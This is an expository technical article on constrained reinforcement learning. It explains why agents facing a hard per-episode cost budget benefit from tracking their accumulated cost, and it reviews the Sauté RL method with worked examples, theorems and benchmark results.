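# Representing accumulated cost in the state of constrained reinforcement learning agents

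## When an agent needs to know what it has already spent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, and a limit on it that the algorithm has to find a way to respect. Cost might stand for fuel, collisions, or the time a robot spends above a safe speed. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that subtracting points from the reward for every collision is a poor substitute for a limit, because nobody can check the right number of points in advance. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too severe a penalty can stop the agent from learning anything.

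In most of these algorithms, the agent's input describes its surroundings but not how much cost it has accumulated since the episode began. An agent with its whole budget left therefore behaves the same way as one in the same spot with nothing left. This omission is a defect for some kinds of cost limit, but for the kind that most of the field studies, it is provably harmless, at least in theory.

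### Policies, budgets and two kinds of limit

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action based only on the current state. A time-dependent policy also uses the step number, and a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. The value function V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows π, often with a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards.

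Without constraints, memory buys nothing. The best achievable values obey the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, for whichever action makes that sum largest. The past appears nowhere in it. (If episodes end after a fixed number of steps, the clock has to count as part of the state.)

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c(s, a) and a budget d, the limit on total cost in an episode. The accumulated cost is the sum of the costs so far in the current episode, and the remaining budget z is d minus that sum. The limit can mean two quite different things:

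- An expected-cost constraint requires E[c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d, where T is the length of the episode. Cheap episodes can make up for expensive ones.
- An almost-sure constraint requires P(c₁ + … + c_T ≤ d) = 1. Every episode has to stay within the budget.

Ray and colleagues call the CMDP the de facto standard for constrained reinforcement learning, and they define its limits on averages. They also mention limits between an average and a strict cap, such as a limit on the probability of overspending or on the average cost of the worst episodes. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, support the strict cap with the example of a car, which can run only on the fuel it actually has, whatever the average.

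### What the common algorithms take as input

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and a second network, the critic, usually estimates the value function. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) collects a batch of experience with the current policy, then looks for the best improvement that keeps the new policy statistically close to the old one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets a similar effect with less computation by clipping the ratio between new and old action probabilities, which removes the incentive to move that ratio far from 1. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses stored experience from earlier policies and adds a bonus for randomness in the policy to keep the agent exploring. None of these three algorithms accounts for cost.

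Their Lagrangian versions do. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy and C(π) for its expected total cost. A Lagrangian method trains the policy to maximise R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on cost. Meanwhile it moves λ by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)),

with a small step size η, so the weight rises while the policy overspends and falls when there is slack. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) extends TRPO instead. It puts the cost limit inside each update and computes the penalty coefficient afresh every time. That requires approximations, and Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, warn that the resulting errors can hurt performance. Ray and colleagues found, to their surprise, that CPO did poorly beside the Lagrangian methods on Safety Gym, their suite of simulated robot tasks.

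All of these methods usually train a policy π(a | s). The multiplier and the budget affect training, but the network doesn't take either of them, or the accumulated cost, as an input. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) argue in *Sauté RL* that an agent's actions should intuitively depend on the constraint in some way, and that it isn't clear whether a policy of this form can be optimal in a CMDP. Older theory resolves this doubt for expected-cost constraints.

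### Why a limit on the average needs no memory

The result appears in Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook on CMDPs. For any policy, however it uses history, let pₜ(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a, and let pₜ(s) be the probability that it is in s at that step. Expected reward is the sum of pₜ(s, a) r(s, a) over all steps, states and actions, and expected cost is the same sum with c in place of r. So any other policy with the same pₜ(s, a) has the same expected reward and cost.

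We can now build a policy that uses only the current state and the time step. In state s at step t, it takes action a with probability pₜ(s, a) / pₜ(s), where pₜ gives the probabilities under the original policy. Both policies start from the same distribution over states. If their state distributions match at step t, their state-action distributions also match at step t by construction. Their state distributions then match at step t + 1, because transitions depend only on the current state and action. By induction, the two policies have the same state-action distribution at every step.

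If the horizon is infinite and the same discount applies to reward and cost, the agent doesn't need to know the time step either. Szepesvári (2020) gives the full proof in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. It adds up the discounted frequencies over all steps, takes the same ratio, and shows that both policies satisfy one linear equation with a single solution. Wei and Chen (2014), in *Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes with Finite-horizon Expected Total Cost Criteria*, prove a version for finite horizons in continuous time. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023), in *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*, extend the equivalence to continuous state spaces, which most robot tasks have.

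A small example, adapted from Mhamed and Gu, shows what the argument preserves and what it discards. An episode has ten steps, one state and a budget of 5. At each step the agent either acts, which earns reward 1 and incurs cost 1, or waits, which does neither. Consider an agent that tosses a coin at the start of the episode and then either acts at every step or never acts, so it has to remember the result of the toss. Its memoryless counterpart acts with probability 1/2 at each step. Both agents average a reward of 5 and a cost of 5, so both meet the expected-cost constraint, and no policy that meets it can earn more on average.

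But the coin-tosser exceeds the budget in half its episodes, while the memoryless agent does so only when it incurs the cost six or more times, which has probability 386/1024, or about 38%. Matching the frequencies makes the average totals equal, but the totals can still be spread differently around that average.

The example also shows why memoryless policies sometimes have to randomise. Without a clock, the only deterministic choices here are to pay always, which costs 10, or never, which earns nothing. Szepesvári uses a similar case to show that it is a mistake to treat the problem as an ordinary one with reward r − λc once the right multiplier λ is known. In the ten-step task, no fixed λ singles out the policy that pays half the time. At the right value, λ = 1, a payment is worth 1 − 1 = 0, so every policy is equally good, including the one that pays ten times. If λ is slightly below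 1, the best policy is to pay always, and if it is slightly above 1, the best policy is never to pay.

The memoryless guarantee assumes one fixed set of transition probabilities and a limit that applies once, from the start of the episode. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) considers uncertain transitions, where the policy must cope with the worst case. It adds accumulated cost to the state even though the constraint is on expected cost, and memoryless policies are optimal in that larger state. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies limits on the cost from particular states onward. In one of its examples, every acceptable memoryless policy earns zero, and knowing the time step doesn't help, but a history-dependent policy earns more.

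### How well multipliers hit the average in practice

The theorem guarantees that a good memoryless policy exists, but the best recent evidence suggests that finding it is hard. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained the Lagrangian form of PPO 2,480 times on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Four are navigation tasks, and in the other four a simulated body must run as fast as possible under a speed limit. They first trained with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds for each, to map the return (total reward) achieved at each level of cost. The multiplier that brought cost to a given limit differed widely from task to task, and so did the results of different seeds at the same multiplier.

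They then compared a fixed multiplier, picked for each limit from that map, with the gradient rule given above and a PID controller. The PID controller, a method from control engineering, also adjusts the multiplier automatically, but reacts directly to the size of the current overshoot as well. Neither automatic rule consistently did best. On a navigation task called Goal, with a limit of 10, the gradient rule ended at an average cost of 9.06 and a return of 6.62. The PID rule reached a return of 22.34, but its cost was 27.47, nearly three times the limit. With the limit at 25, all three methods exceeded it, two of them by about half a unit. On another task, Circle, the fixed multiplier chosen for a limit of 25 ended at a cost of 4.75, with almost no loss of return.

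Tuning could explain some of this variation, since Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of the PID controller. Their preliminary runs with SAC also showed trade-offs of a different shape, so the numbers for PPO may not carry over. Even so, if the ranking of two standard update rules flips when the limit moves from 10 to 25, a modest gain over one baseline at one limit is weak evidence that an input added to the policy had any effect.

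The multiplier responds to average cost over batches of past episodes. Within an episode, it has the same value whether the agent has spent none of its budget or all of it, so the agent can't use even a well-tuned multiplier to decide when to stop.

### Why a limit on every episode is different

Now suppose that the budget of 5 applies to every episode. If a memoryless agent without a clock pays with any positive probability p, it pays with that probability at all ten steps, and eventually some episode will contain six payments. The only safe choice is therefore p = 0, which earns nothing. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, prove the general point with an example of this kind, in which the best policy takes the rewarding but damaging action as often as the budget allows and then leaves, while the only safe memoryless policy leaves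 at once.

The agent can solve this task using only a clock, although Mhamed and Gu conclude from their version of the task that the agent needs to know its accumulated cost. It pays at the first five steps and waits for the rest, earning 5 without ever overspending. Each payment costs exactly 1, so the agent can infer its spending from the time.

Making the costs random separates the two kinds of memory. Each payment still earns 1, but it now incurs its cost of 1 only half the time, and waiting remains free. An agent with only a clock still earns at most 5, because it can pay at no more than five steps. If its policy paid with positive probability at six or more steps, some episodes would contain six payments that all incurred their cost. The chance of this is only 1 in 64 for any six payments, but the hard limit rules it out however rare it is. Counting its own payments wouldn't help the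 agent, because it still wouldn't know which of them incurred a cost.

An agent that receives its accumulated cost can do much better by paying until that cost reaches 5. It gets to pay at a given step exactly when its earlier payments have cost 4 or less in total. For the first five steps that is certain. After that, the probability is the chance of at most four heads in k tosses of a fair coin, where k is the number of payments already made:

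| Step | Payments so far (k) | Probability that the agent can still pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 to 4 | 1 at each step |
| 6 | 5 | 31/32 ≈ 0.969 |
| 7 | 6 | 57/64 ≈ 0.891 |
| 8 | 7 | 99/128 ≈ 0.773 |
| 9 | 8 | 163/256 ≈ 0.637 |
| 10 | 9 | 1/2 = 0.500 |

The expected number of times the agent incurs a cost is the sum of these probabilities, 5 + 3.77 = 8.77. The average cost is half of that, about 4.38, and no episode costs more than 5.

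Under an expected-cost constraint, the agent in the same task can pay at every step, because ten payments cost 5 on average, and it earns a reward of 10. This policy needs neither memory nor a clock, but it overspends in about 38% of episodes. Replacing the average limit with a hard one reduces the reward by 1.23 if the agent knows what it has spent and by 5 if it has only a clock, so most of the loss in the second case comes from missing information.

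The gap depends on how unpredictable the costs are. If each payment incurs its cost nine times in ten, the same calculation gives 5.56 for the agent with cost memory and 5 for the agent with a clock. If payments always cost 1, the gap is zero. Cost memory helps most when costs are random and the limit binds in every episode. It helps only to the extent that the rest of the input doesn't already reveal the spending. For example, a car whose state includes a fuel gauge wouldn't gain much from also tracking the fuel it has used.

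McMahan and Zhu show that an agent can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward by not knowing what it has already spent. In their example, the first step costs either the whole budget or nothing, with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can decline or spend an amount equal to the whole budget to earn a reward x. If it knows what the first step cost, it can take the reward whenever the budget allows and earn x/2 on average. Otherwise it must always decline, because the budget may already be gone, and it earns 0. The reward x can be any size. The policies they consider all have access to the current time step, so knowing the time step does not prevent the loss.

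Constraining only the average cost doesn't work either. In the same example, a policy that meets the expected-cost constraint can take the reward half the time and, as a result, spend twice the budget in a quarter of episodes. If first-step costs are rarer but larger, the overshoot can be arbitrarily large. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for episodes that stop once the agent exceeds its budget. In one example, a learner that controls only the average cost settles on the wrong action. In another, the right action in the same state depends on the remaining budget.

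The agent doesn't need a full record of its past costs and when it incurred them. Castellano and colleagues prove that, with costs of 0 or 1, a policy that receives the state and the remaining budget z does as well as any history-dependent policy. They also define a minimal budget for each state-action pair, which is the smallest z from which the agent can take that action and still be certain of finishing within the limit. An action is safe exactly when z is at least that large. In the ten-step task the minimal budget is 1 for paying and 0 for waiting, which recovers the rule of paying until the budget is gone. McMahan and Zhu show that accumulated cost is also sufficient for general costs and several budgets at once, with a clock as part of the policy. The best policy no longer has to randomise. However, their problem includes the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable items under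 a weight limit) as a special case, so solving it exactly is NP-hard.

An agent doesn't need to track accumulated cost when a limit isn't a budget. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) point out that limits on joint torque or ground force apply at every moment, so staying well below them earlier doesn't permit an agent to exceed them later. For such limits, they use a method that doesn't track accumulated cost but cuts the credit for current and future reward whenever a violation occurs. They also prove that a rule of this type, which depends only on the current state and action, can't reproduce an exact budget on each episode unless the state includes accumulated cost.

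### What a penalty does to a critic without cost memory

Reward reshaping is a simple way to add a hard cost limit to a standard algorithm. It leaves the reward unchanged while the agent is within budget and subtracts a large penalty once the agent exceeds it. This penalty depends on the accumulated cost as well as the current state and action, but the network doesn't receive the accumulated cost as input. The same cost, incurred in the same state at the same step, can therefore trigger the penalty in one episode and not in another. The Lagrangian penalty λc(s, a) doesn't have this problem because each unit of cost adds the same amount, regardless of how much cost the agent has already accumulated.

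In a version of the ten-step task with random costs, a penalty of 20 applies to the payment that first takes accumulated cost past 5. At the last step, paying is worth 1 to an agent with accumulated cost 3 and 1 − ½ × 20 = −9 to an agent with accumulated cost 5. A critic that receives only the state and the clock must give both agents the same value. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) contains a two-line proof that the larger of the two errors is at least half the gap between the true values. The proof is written for a missing clock but holds for any missing variable. Here the gap is 10, and the best compromise, −4, is wrong by 5 in both cases.

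In training, the critic's estimate tends towards an average over histories, weighted by how often each occurs, and this average guides the policy updates. Suppose the agent has paid at every step so far. After nine payments, its accumulated cost is exactly 5 in about 24.6% of episodes, so the average value of a tenth payment is 1 − 0.246 × 10, or about −1.46. Training therefore discourages the tenth payment in every episode, including the half in which accumulated cost is 4 or less and paying carries no risk.

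Experiments that hide the remaining time from an agent suggest that real networks behave in much this way. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO on 19 simulated control tasks with fixed time limits, with and without the remaining time as an input. Without it, states that differ only in the time left look identical, so the critic receives conflicting targets for the same input. On a pole-balancing task, the true value falls steadily as time runs out, but standard PPO learned a constant value. Adding the remaining time improved performance and stability on several of the tasks, most of all without discounting, where standard PPO often diverged drastically.

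The parallel with cost is imperfect, because time passes at the same rate whatever the agent does. The result also complicates the evidence for cost inputs. When costs can't be negative, accumulated cost never falls during an episode, so it also serves as a rough clock. An experiment that adds it to an agent without a clock may be measuring the value of knowing the time. In the fixed-cost version of the ten-step task, accumulated cost raises a memoryless agent from 0 to 5 under the hard limit, and so does a clock. To isolate what accumulated cost adds, an experiment must either give both agents a clock or use costs random enough to make time a poor guide to the amount spent.

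With the remaining budget z in the state, the penalty becomes a function of the state and applies only when z is below zero. The Bellman equation holds again, and PPO, TRPO or SAC can train on the modified problem without changes to the algorithm. Sauté RL takes this approach, changing the agent's input and reward together.

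## Remaining budget as a continuous input: Sauté RL

Sauté RL, short for "safety augmented", takes its main idea from control theory. Sootla and colleagues credit Daryin and Kurzhanski, who in 2005 studied a system with one limit on the control signal at every moment and another on total effort, the integral of the squared signal over the whole run. Daryin and Kurzhanski added a variable k to the system's state, where k starts at the allowed total and falls at a rate equal to the squared signal. The limit on total effort then becomes a condition on the final state, k ≥ 0, and the controller can treat k like any other part of the state.

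Daryin and Kurzhanski assumed that the controller's designer knows the equations of motion. Sauté RL drops that assumption and allows random transitions. Earlier work in reinforcement learning had added a Lagrange multiplier or a tail-risk variable to the state, but Sootla and colleagues argue that the remaining budget is a more intuitive measure of risk within an episode. They also note that the earlier methods had not been extended to algorithms such as PPO, TRPO and SAC.

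### From a limit on the total to a variable in the state

Suppose that a discount factor γ shrinks later costs, and number the steps from 0. After step t, the part of the budget that remains is

w(t) = d − [c(0) + γc(1) + … + γᵗc(t)].

This quantity is awkward as an input, because updating it requires the step number: the next cost counts with weight γᵗ⁺¹. Sauté RL therefore tracks z(t) = w(t−1)/γᵗ, which rescales the remaining budget to the value of costs at the current step. Substituting gives

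z(t+1) = [w(t−1) − γᵗc(t)] / γᵗ⁺¹ = [z(t) − c(t)] / γ, with z(0) = d.

The new z depends only on the old z and the current cost, so the state and z together are Markov. With γ = 1, z is the remaining budget.

Since costs can't be negative, z never recovers after it falls below zero. A limit on the final total is therefore the same as requiring z ≥ 0 at every step. (This fails for a car that can refuel, because a trip may run out of fuel halfway and still balance overall.) The equivalence lets the algorithm penalise overspending when it happens. Sootla and colleagues write the task as a cost to minimise and replace that cost with infinity once z is negative. In terms of reward, and with a large finite number n in place of infinity, the agent trains on

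r̃(s, z, a) = r(s, a) if z ≥ 0, and −n if z < 0.

The penalty replaces the task reward at every remaining step of the episode, so overspending early is much worse for the agent than overspending near the end.

Sootla and colleagues implement both changes as a wrapper, a layer of code around the simulated environment that adds z to the observation and swaps the reward. The wrapper also divides by the budget d, so z starts at 1 and follows z ← (z − c/d)/γ. This z stays between zero and one only if γ = 1, and only until the agent overspends, although they describe it as always lying in that range. With γ = 0.99, an agent that incurs no cost for 200 steps has a z of about 7.5.

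Here is a six-step episode with a budget of 10, a reward of 1 at each step and n = 20:

| Step | Cost | z after the step (γ = 1) | Normalised z | Reward used in training | z after the step if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 0.7 | 1 | 7.78 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 0.7 | 1 | 8.64 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.51 |
| 5 | 2 | −1 | −0.1 | −20 | 1.68 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | −0.1 | −20 | 1.86 |

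The task reward is 6, but with γ = 1 the agent trains on a total of 4 − 40 = −36. At step 5 it had 1 unit of budget left and took an action that cost 2. With z = 3, the same action would have stayed within the budget.

The table follows the order of operations in OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library whose version of the wrapper updates z before choosing the reward. If the wrapper instead used the z from before the action, as in the formula, an agent that first exceeded its budget on the last step would not be penalised. OmniSafe also penalises z = 0, which the original condition allows. This can matter when costs are whole numbers, because an agent that uses exactly its budget gets the penalty.

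The last column shows a bigger problem. With γ = 0.9, z never becomes negative, although the episode costs 11 against a budget of 10, because the discounted total is only 9.01. A limit on discounted cost gives less weight to later costs than a limit on total cost does. To compensate, OmniSafe multiplies the budget by (1 − γᵀ)/((1 − γ)T), where T is the episode length. This factor is right if costs are spread evenly over the episode. But with γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, a budget of 25 becomes 2.5, so a cost of 3 at the first step already exceeds it, while a total cost of 25 in the second half of the episode uses up less than 0.2.

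Sootla and colleagues avoid the issue by setting γ = 1 for z in all their experiments. Later evidence supports that choice. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained a related agent with discounted and undiscounted tracking, and the discounted version did substantially worse than every other variant they tried. They suggest this is because safety benchmarks measure undiscounted cost, and because repeated division by γ inflates early costs, which means the agent has to learn to act over a much wider range of z.

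### What the theorems prove

Sootla and colleagues show that, in a deterministic environment, the original constrained problem, its Lagrangian form and the reshaped problem with an infinite penalty have the same optimal policies. They also prove two results for environments with random transitions.

The first concerns finite n. It assumes that the reshaped task cost is bounded, that the set of actions is closed and bounded, and that small changes in state or action change the distribution of the next state only slightly. Under these conditions a Bellman equation holds in the larger state. In terms of reward, it reads

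Vₙ(s, z) = maxₐ { r̃(s, z, a) + γᵣ E[Vₙ(s′, z′)] },

where γᵣ is the discount factor for reward. An optimal policy therefore needs only s and z. As n grows, the optimal values also converge to those of the problem with an infinite penalty.

The second result is that the problem with the infinite penalty and the problem with the almost-sure constraint have the same optimal policies, provided a safe policy exists. If a policy exceeds the budget with any positive probability, its expected penalty is infinite. A policy with a finite expected penalty therefore stays within budget almost surely, and for such policies the reshaped objective equals the original one.

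Nobody can train with an infinite penalty, though, and a finite one can make it optimal to risk exceeding the budget. Suppose an agent at the last step of an episode can do nothing and earn 0, or take an action that earns 1 but has probability p of exceeding the budget and receiving −n instead. The action's expected value is (1 − p) − pn, which is positive when p is below 1/(1 + n). With n = 200, the optimal policy accepts any risk below about 0.5%, whereas an almost-sure constraint allows none. Raising n shrinks the acceptable risk but never removes it, and Sootla and colleagues note that the optimal policies needn't converge to the infinite-penalty policy even though the values do.

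SAC can add to the problem because it rewards randomness, so its ideal policy gives every action some probability, including unsafe ones. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that, for policies of this type, a large enough penalty gives approximate safety, which is weaker than never leaving the safe region.

Neural networks add their own errors. McMahan and Zhu prove that under a hard limit, the best achievable reward is a discontinuous function of the budget. For example, an action that costs 5 is available when z = 5 but not when z = 4.99. A network that varies smoothly with z can only approximate this jump, and its errors occur at the boundary, where they matter most. McMahan and Zhu need no penalty because they remove any action that could exceed the remaining budget. This guarantees that the limit holds, but it requires knowing which costs each action can produce, and a standard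 deep reinforcement learning agent doesn't have that information.

### Results on pendulums and robots

Sootla and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and evaluated each policy on 100 episodes. They scored all methods on the original task reward, without the penalty. Their main figures are box plots, which show outlying episodes that an average would hide.

In the first task, pendulum swing-up, the agent has to raise a hanging pole and keep it up. The safety cost peaks at 1 when the pole is 25 degrees to one side of upright and falls to zero 50 degrees away from that angle in either direction, so even an upright pole costs 0.5 per step. After 300 epochs of training, the Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC stayed within the budget of 30 in every test episode, while CPO and the Lagrangian versions of all three algorithms exceeded it in some. Sauté SAC had the best overall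 performance. It remained safer than Lagrangian SAC when Sootla and colleagues shrank the networks from 256 units per layer to 64, although the larger networks performed better.

Sauté RL also applies the wrapper to MBPO and PETS, two algorithms that learn a model of the environment and use it to train a policy or to plan. Both lost some task performance but stayed within the budget in testing. The PETS results come from only 25 test episodes per seed.

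The double pendulum is a harder test. The agent has to balance two linked poles for up to 200 steps, with the same safety cost on the first pole and a budget of 40. Keeping that pole upright for the whole episode would incur a total cost of 100. Reward and cost therefore rise together, and the agent has to decide how to use a budget that can't cover the full episode. Lagrangian TRPO and CPO met the limit on average by favouring reward from some starting positions and safety from others, and some of their episodes looked like those of unconstrained TRPO. Sauté TRPO did best overall. Tuning doesn't seem to explain this, since Sootla and colleagues tried several settings for Lagrangian TRPO and found none significantly better than the default.

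These tests can't establish that a policy is safe with probability one, although the paper's wording sometimes suggests they do. A policy that overspends in 3% of episodes still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 episodes without overspending.

The remaining tasks are Reacher, in which a robot arm must avoid an unsafe region, and two Safety Gym tasks, in which a Point or Car robot must reach a goal near a hazard. The following figures come from data collected during training. Each cost entry gives the mean followed by the 99th percentile. The budget was 10 for Reacher and 20 for Point.

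| TRPO variant or CPO | Reacher return | Reacher cost | Point return | Point cost | Car return | Car cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | −60.85 | 18.15 / 19.36 | 2.89 | 16.18 / 55.08 | 2.96 | 19.88 / 68.02 |
| Sauté | −61.35 | 4.51 / 9.12 | 2.77 | 0.19 / 0.00 | 2.81 | 0.22 / 0.00 |
| Lagrangian | −61.15 | 6.44 / 14.85 | 2.96 | 19.21 / 55.05 | 2.91 | 16.65 / 64.07 |
| PID Lagrangian | −61.17 | 5.68 / 10.94 | 2.90 | 18.24 / 59.78 | 2.91 | 13.72 / 83.00 |
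| Tail-risk Lagrangian | −60.91 | 7.81 / 17.41 | 2.90 | 0.93 / 33.02 | 2.72 | 1.02 / 39.00 |
| CPO | −60.88 | 9.95 / 13.18 | 2.93 | 17.92 / 58.04 | 2.91 | 16.75 / 73.00 |

The tail-risk method is the closest to Sauté RL in aim because it limits the mean cost of the worst 1% of episodes. On Reacher, only Sauté TRPO kept its 99th percentile of cost below the budget, though with a slightly lower return. However, none of the Lagrangian methods converged on that task.

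On the Safety Gym tasks, Sauté TRPO had almost no cost in nearly all episodes, but a few episodes exceeded the limit in the separate evaluation of the trained policies. The Point figures suggest that these rare failures were large, because if at most 1% of episodes incurred any cost and the overall mean was 0.19, those episodes cost about 19 or more on average. Average task performance fell, mostly because of a few episodes with very poor returns. Most episodes earned about as much as those of Lagrangian TRPO. Sootla and colleagues think that in the poor episodes the policy put safety ahead of the task. They also note that Safety Gym's task rewards are close to zero by design, which makes it harder to replace them with a penalty.

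Two features of the set-up favour Sauté RL here. Sootla and colleagues chose the budget to match the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, so methods that limit only average cost had almost nothing to correct. The Lagrangian methods and CPO exceeded the budget in many episodes but met it on average, as they were trained to do. Sootla and colleagues also tuned Sauté TRPO on these tasks but left Lagrangian TRPO and CPO at their default settings.

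Safety Gym usually places hazards at random. Sootla and colleagues fixed their positions to exclude layouts in which no policy could meet a hard limit. This is reasonable for testing the method, but the results provide little evidence about what happens when some episodes have no safe solution.

The Safety Gym results are also weak evidence that the budget input itself helps. The agent incurred no cost in at least 99% of the measured Point and Car episodes, so z stayed at its starting value throughout and couldn't guide the agent's decisions. The input might have helped earlier in training, when the agent still hit hazards, but the final behaviour looks like simple hazard avoidance.

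### Separating the input from the penalty

Sauté RL makes two changes, and Sootla and colleagues tested Sauté TRPO with each one removed in turn. They report the results only as box plots.

With z kept in the input but the penalty removed, the agent behaved much like unconstrained TRPO on the double pendulum. This is expected, because the reward then doesn't depend on z, so the agent has no reason to respond to it.

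With the penalty kept but z hidden, the double-pendulum agent incurred much less cost than the limit allowed and did significantly worse on the task. As in the ten-step task, an agent that can't see its accumulated cost holds back even when incurring more would be safe. Reward and cost rise together on the double pendulum, so leaving budget unused lowers reward.

On pendulum swing-up, hiding z made little difference. All the test episodes started with the pole in nearly the same position, so they unfolded in nearly the same way, and the remaining budget at each moment was about the same in each episode. The agent could therefore infer roughly how much of the budget it had used from the pole's position and speed. Sootla and colleagues conclude that the effect of adding z to the state is easy to overlook, and it could well go undetected on a benchmark with a narrow range of starting positions.

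This evidence suggests that the penalty makes the agent safer and that the remaining-budget input recovers some of the reward lost to the penalty. But the evidence for the input's benefit comes from one algorithm on one task at one budget. The experiment also didn't include an agent that observes the time, so some of the gain may come from knowing the time.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires provide a cleaner test of the input alone, because their method doesn't change the reward. It is a Lagrangian form of SAC that learns separate distributions of future reward and future cost. It can limit either the average cost or the average overspend, E[max(0, total cost − budget)], which ignores all cost below the budget. They trained five variants on CarGoal1, a Safety Gymnasium task in which a car has to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and tested them with a budget of 25:

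| Quantity limited | Budget in the input? | Starting budget in training | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | No | Fixed | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% |
| Average cost | Yes | Fixed | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| Average cost | Yes | Random | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% |
| Average overspend | Yes | Fixed | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| Average overspend | Yes | Random | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |

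With a limit on average cost and a fixed starting budget, adding z to the input left the return almost unchanged and slightly increased the share of episodes over budget. This agrees with the theorem that an expected-cost constraint needs no memory, although Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that the input could help when the budget was zero. Switching to a limit on overspending cut the share of episodes over budget from 32.6% to 0.7% and reduced the return by 18%. The experiments didn't include a version that limits overspending without z, so they don't show how much of that improvement depends on the input.

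### How large the penalty should be

The constant n is the only setting that Sauté RL adds to the underlying algorithm. Sootla and colleagues used n = 200 for the double pendulum and then tested other values with the same budget of 40. After 600 epochs the results were as follows, with the sign of the task cost reversed so that higher returns are better:

| n | Mean return | 5th to 95th percentile of return | Mean cost | 5th to 95th percentile of cost |
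|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.87 | 61.47 to 86.67 | 37.56 | 32.49 to 39.68 |
| 10 | 71.68 | 64.34 to 83.01 | 38.38 | 36.84 to 39.47 |
| 100 | 79.29 | 72.65 to 91.18 | 37.71 | 35.91 to 39.69 |
| 1,000 | 83.95 | 80.24 to 89.16 | 38.15 | 37.05 to 39.40 |
| 10,000 | 78.95 | 67.24 to 86.73 | 38.09 | 36.94 to 39.50 |
| 100,000 | 76.42 | 67.19 to 85.81 | 37.92 | 36.22 to 39.45 |

The 95th percentile of cost is below 40 in every row, even for n = 0. When n is zero, the agent still has an incentive to stay within budget because it loses all further task reward once it exceeds it. That loss is a substantial penalty in a task that gives a steady reward for balancing.

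The differences in safety appear in the 5% of episodes with the highest cost, which the table leaves out. According to Sootla and colleagues, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of high-cost outlier episodes, but at 10,000 and 100,000 outliers reappeared in both cost and return. They attribute this to numerical problems, because the ordinary task cost per step has a magnitude between zero and one. Training a critic to fit both values near 1 and values near −100,000 will mostly reduce its error on the latter. In theory a larger n is always closer to the hard limit, but in practice the best mean return came at 1,000.

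Another weakness is that the penalty is flat. Moghimi and Ávila Pires observe that it treats all violations as equally bad, so a policy that overspends by 30 gets little indication that overspending by 2 would be an improvement. The agent also has no reason to avoid further cost once the budget is used up. A flat penalty suits limits where the size of the violation doesn't matter, but it poorly suits collisions, where ten are worse than one.

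### One policy for several budgets

The budget enters Sauté RL only as the starting value of z, so changing the budget after training means changing that value. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a budget of 60 and tested them at 40 and 80. These policies performed about as well as policies trained for those budgets, except that some episodes exceeded the limit.

An agent trained with a budget of 60 reaches z = 40 whenever it has accumulated a cost of 20, though usually later in the episode than in the test. It never reaches z = 80 in training, so the test at z = 80 requires the network to extrapolate.

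Sootla and colleagues then drew the starting budget for each training episode at random between 5 and 100. The resulting policies stayed within limits of 40 and 80 more reliably than policies trained only with a budget of 60. This approach covers the range of budgets in training and exposes the agent to many more combinations of state and remaining budget.

In experiments on CarGoal1, flexible policies were less safe than policies trained for a single budget, a difference that the comparison above doesn't rule out. Moghimi and Ávila Pires drew starting budgets from between 0 and 30 for the flexible policies and trained separate policies for each budget with the same number of steps. With the limit on overspending, the flexible policy earned more reward at a budget of 25 (33.3 against 30.1) but exceeded the budget in 9.4% of episodes, compared with 0.7% for the separately trained policy. With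 the limit on average cost, it earned less reward and exceeded the budget more often. The flexible policy saves a lot of training, since a single run covers every budget in the range.

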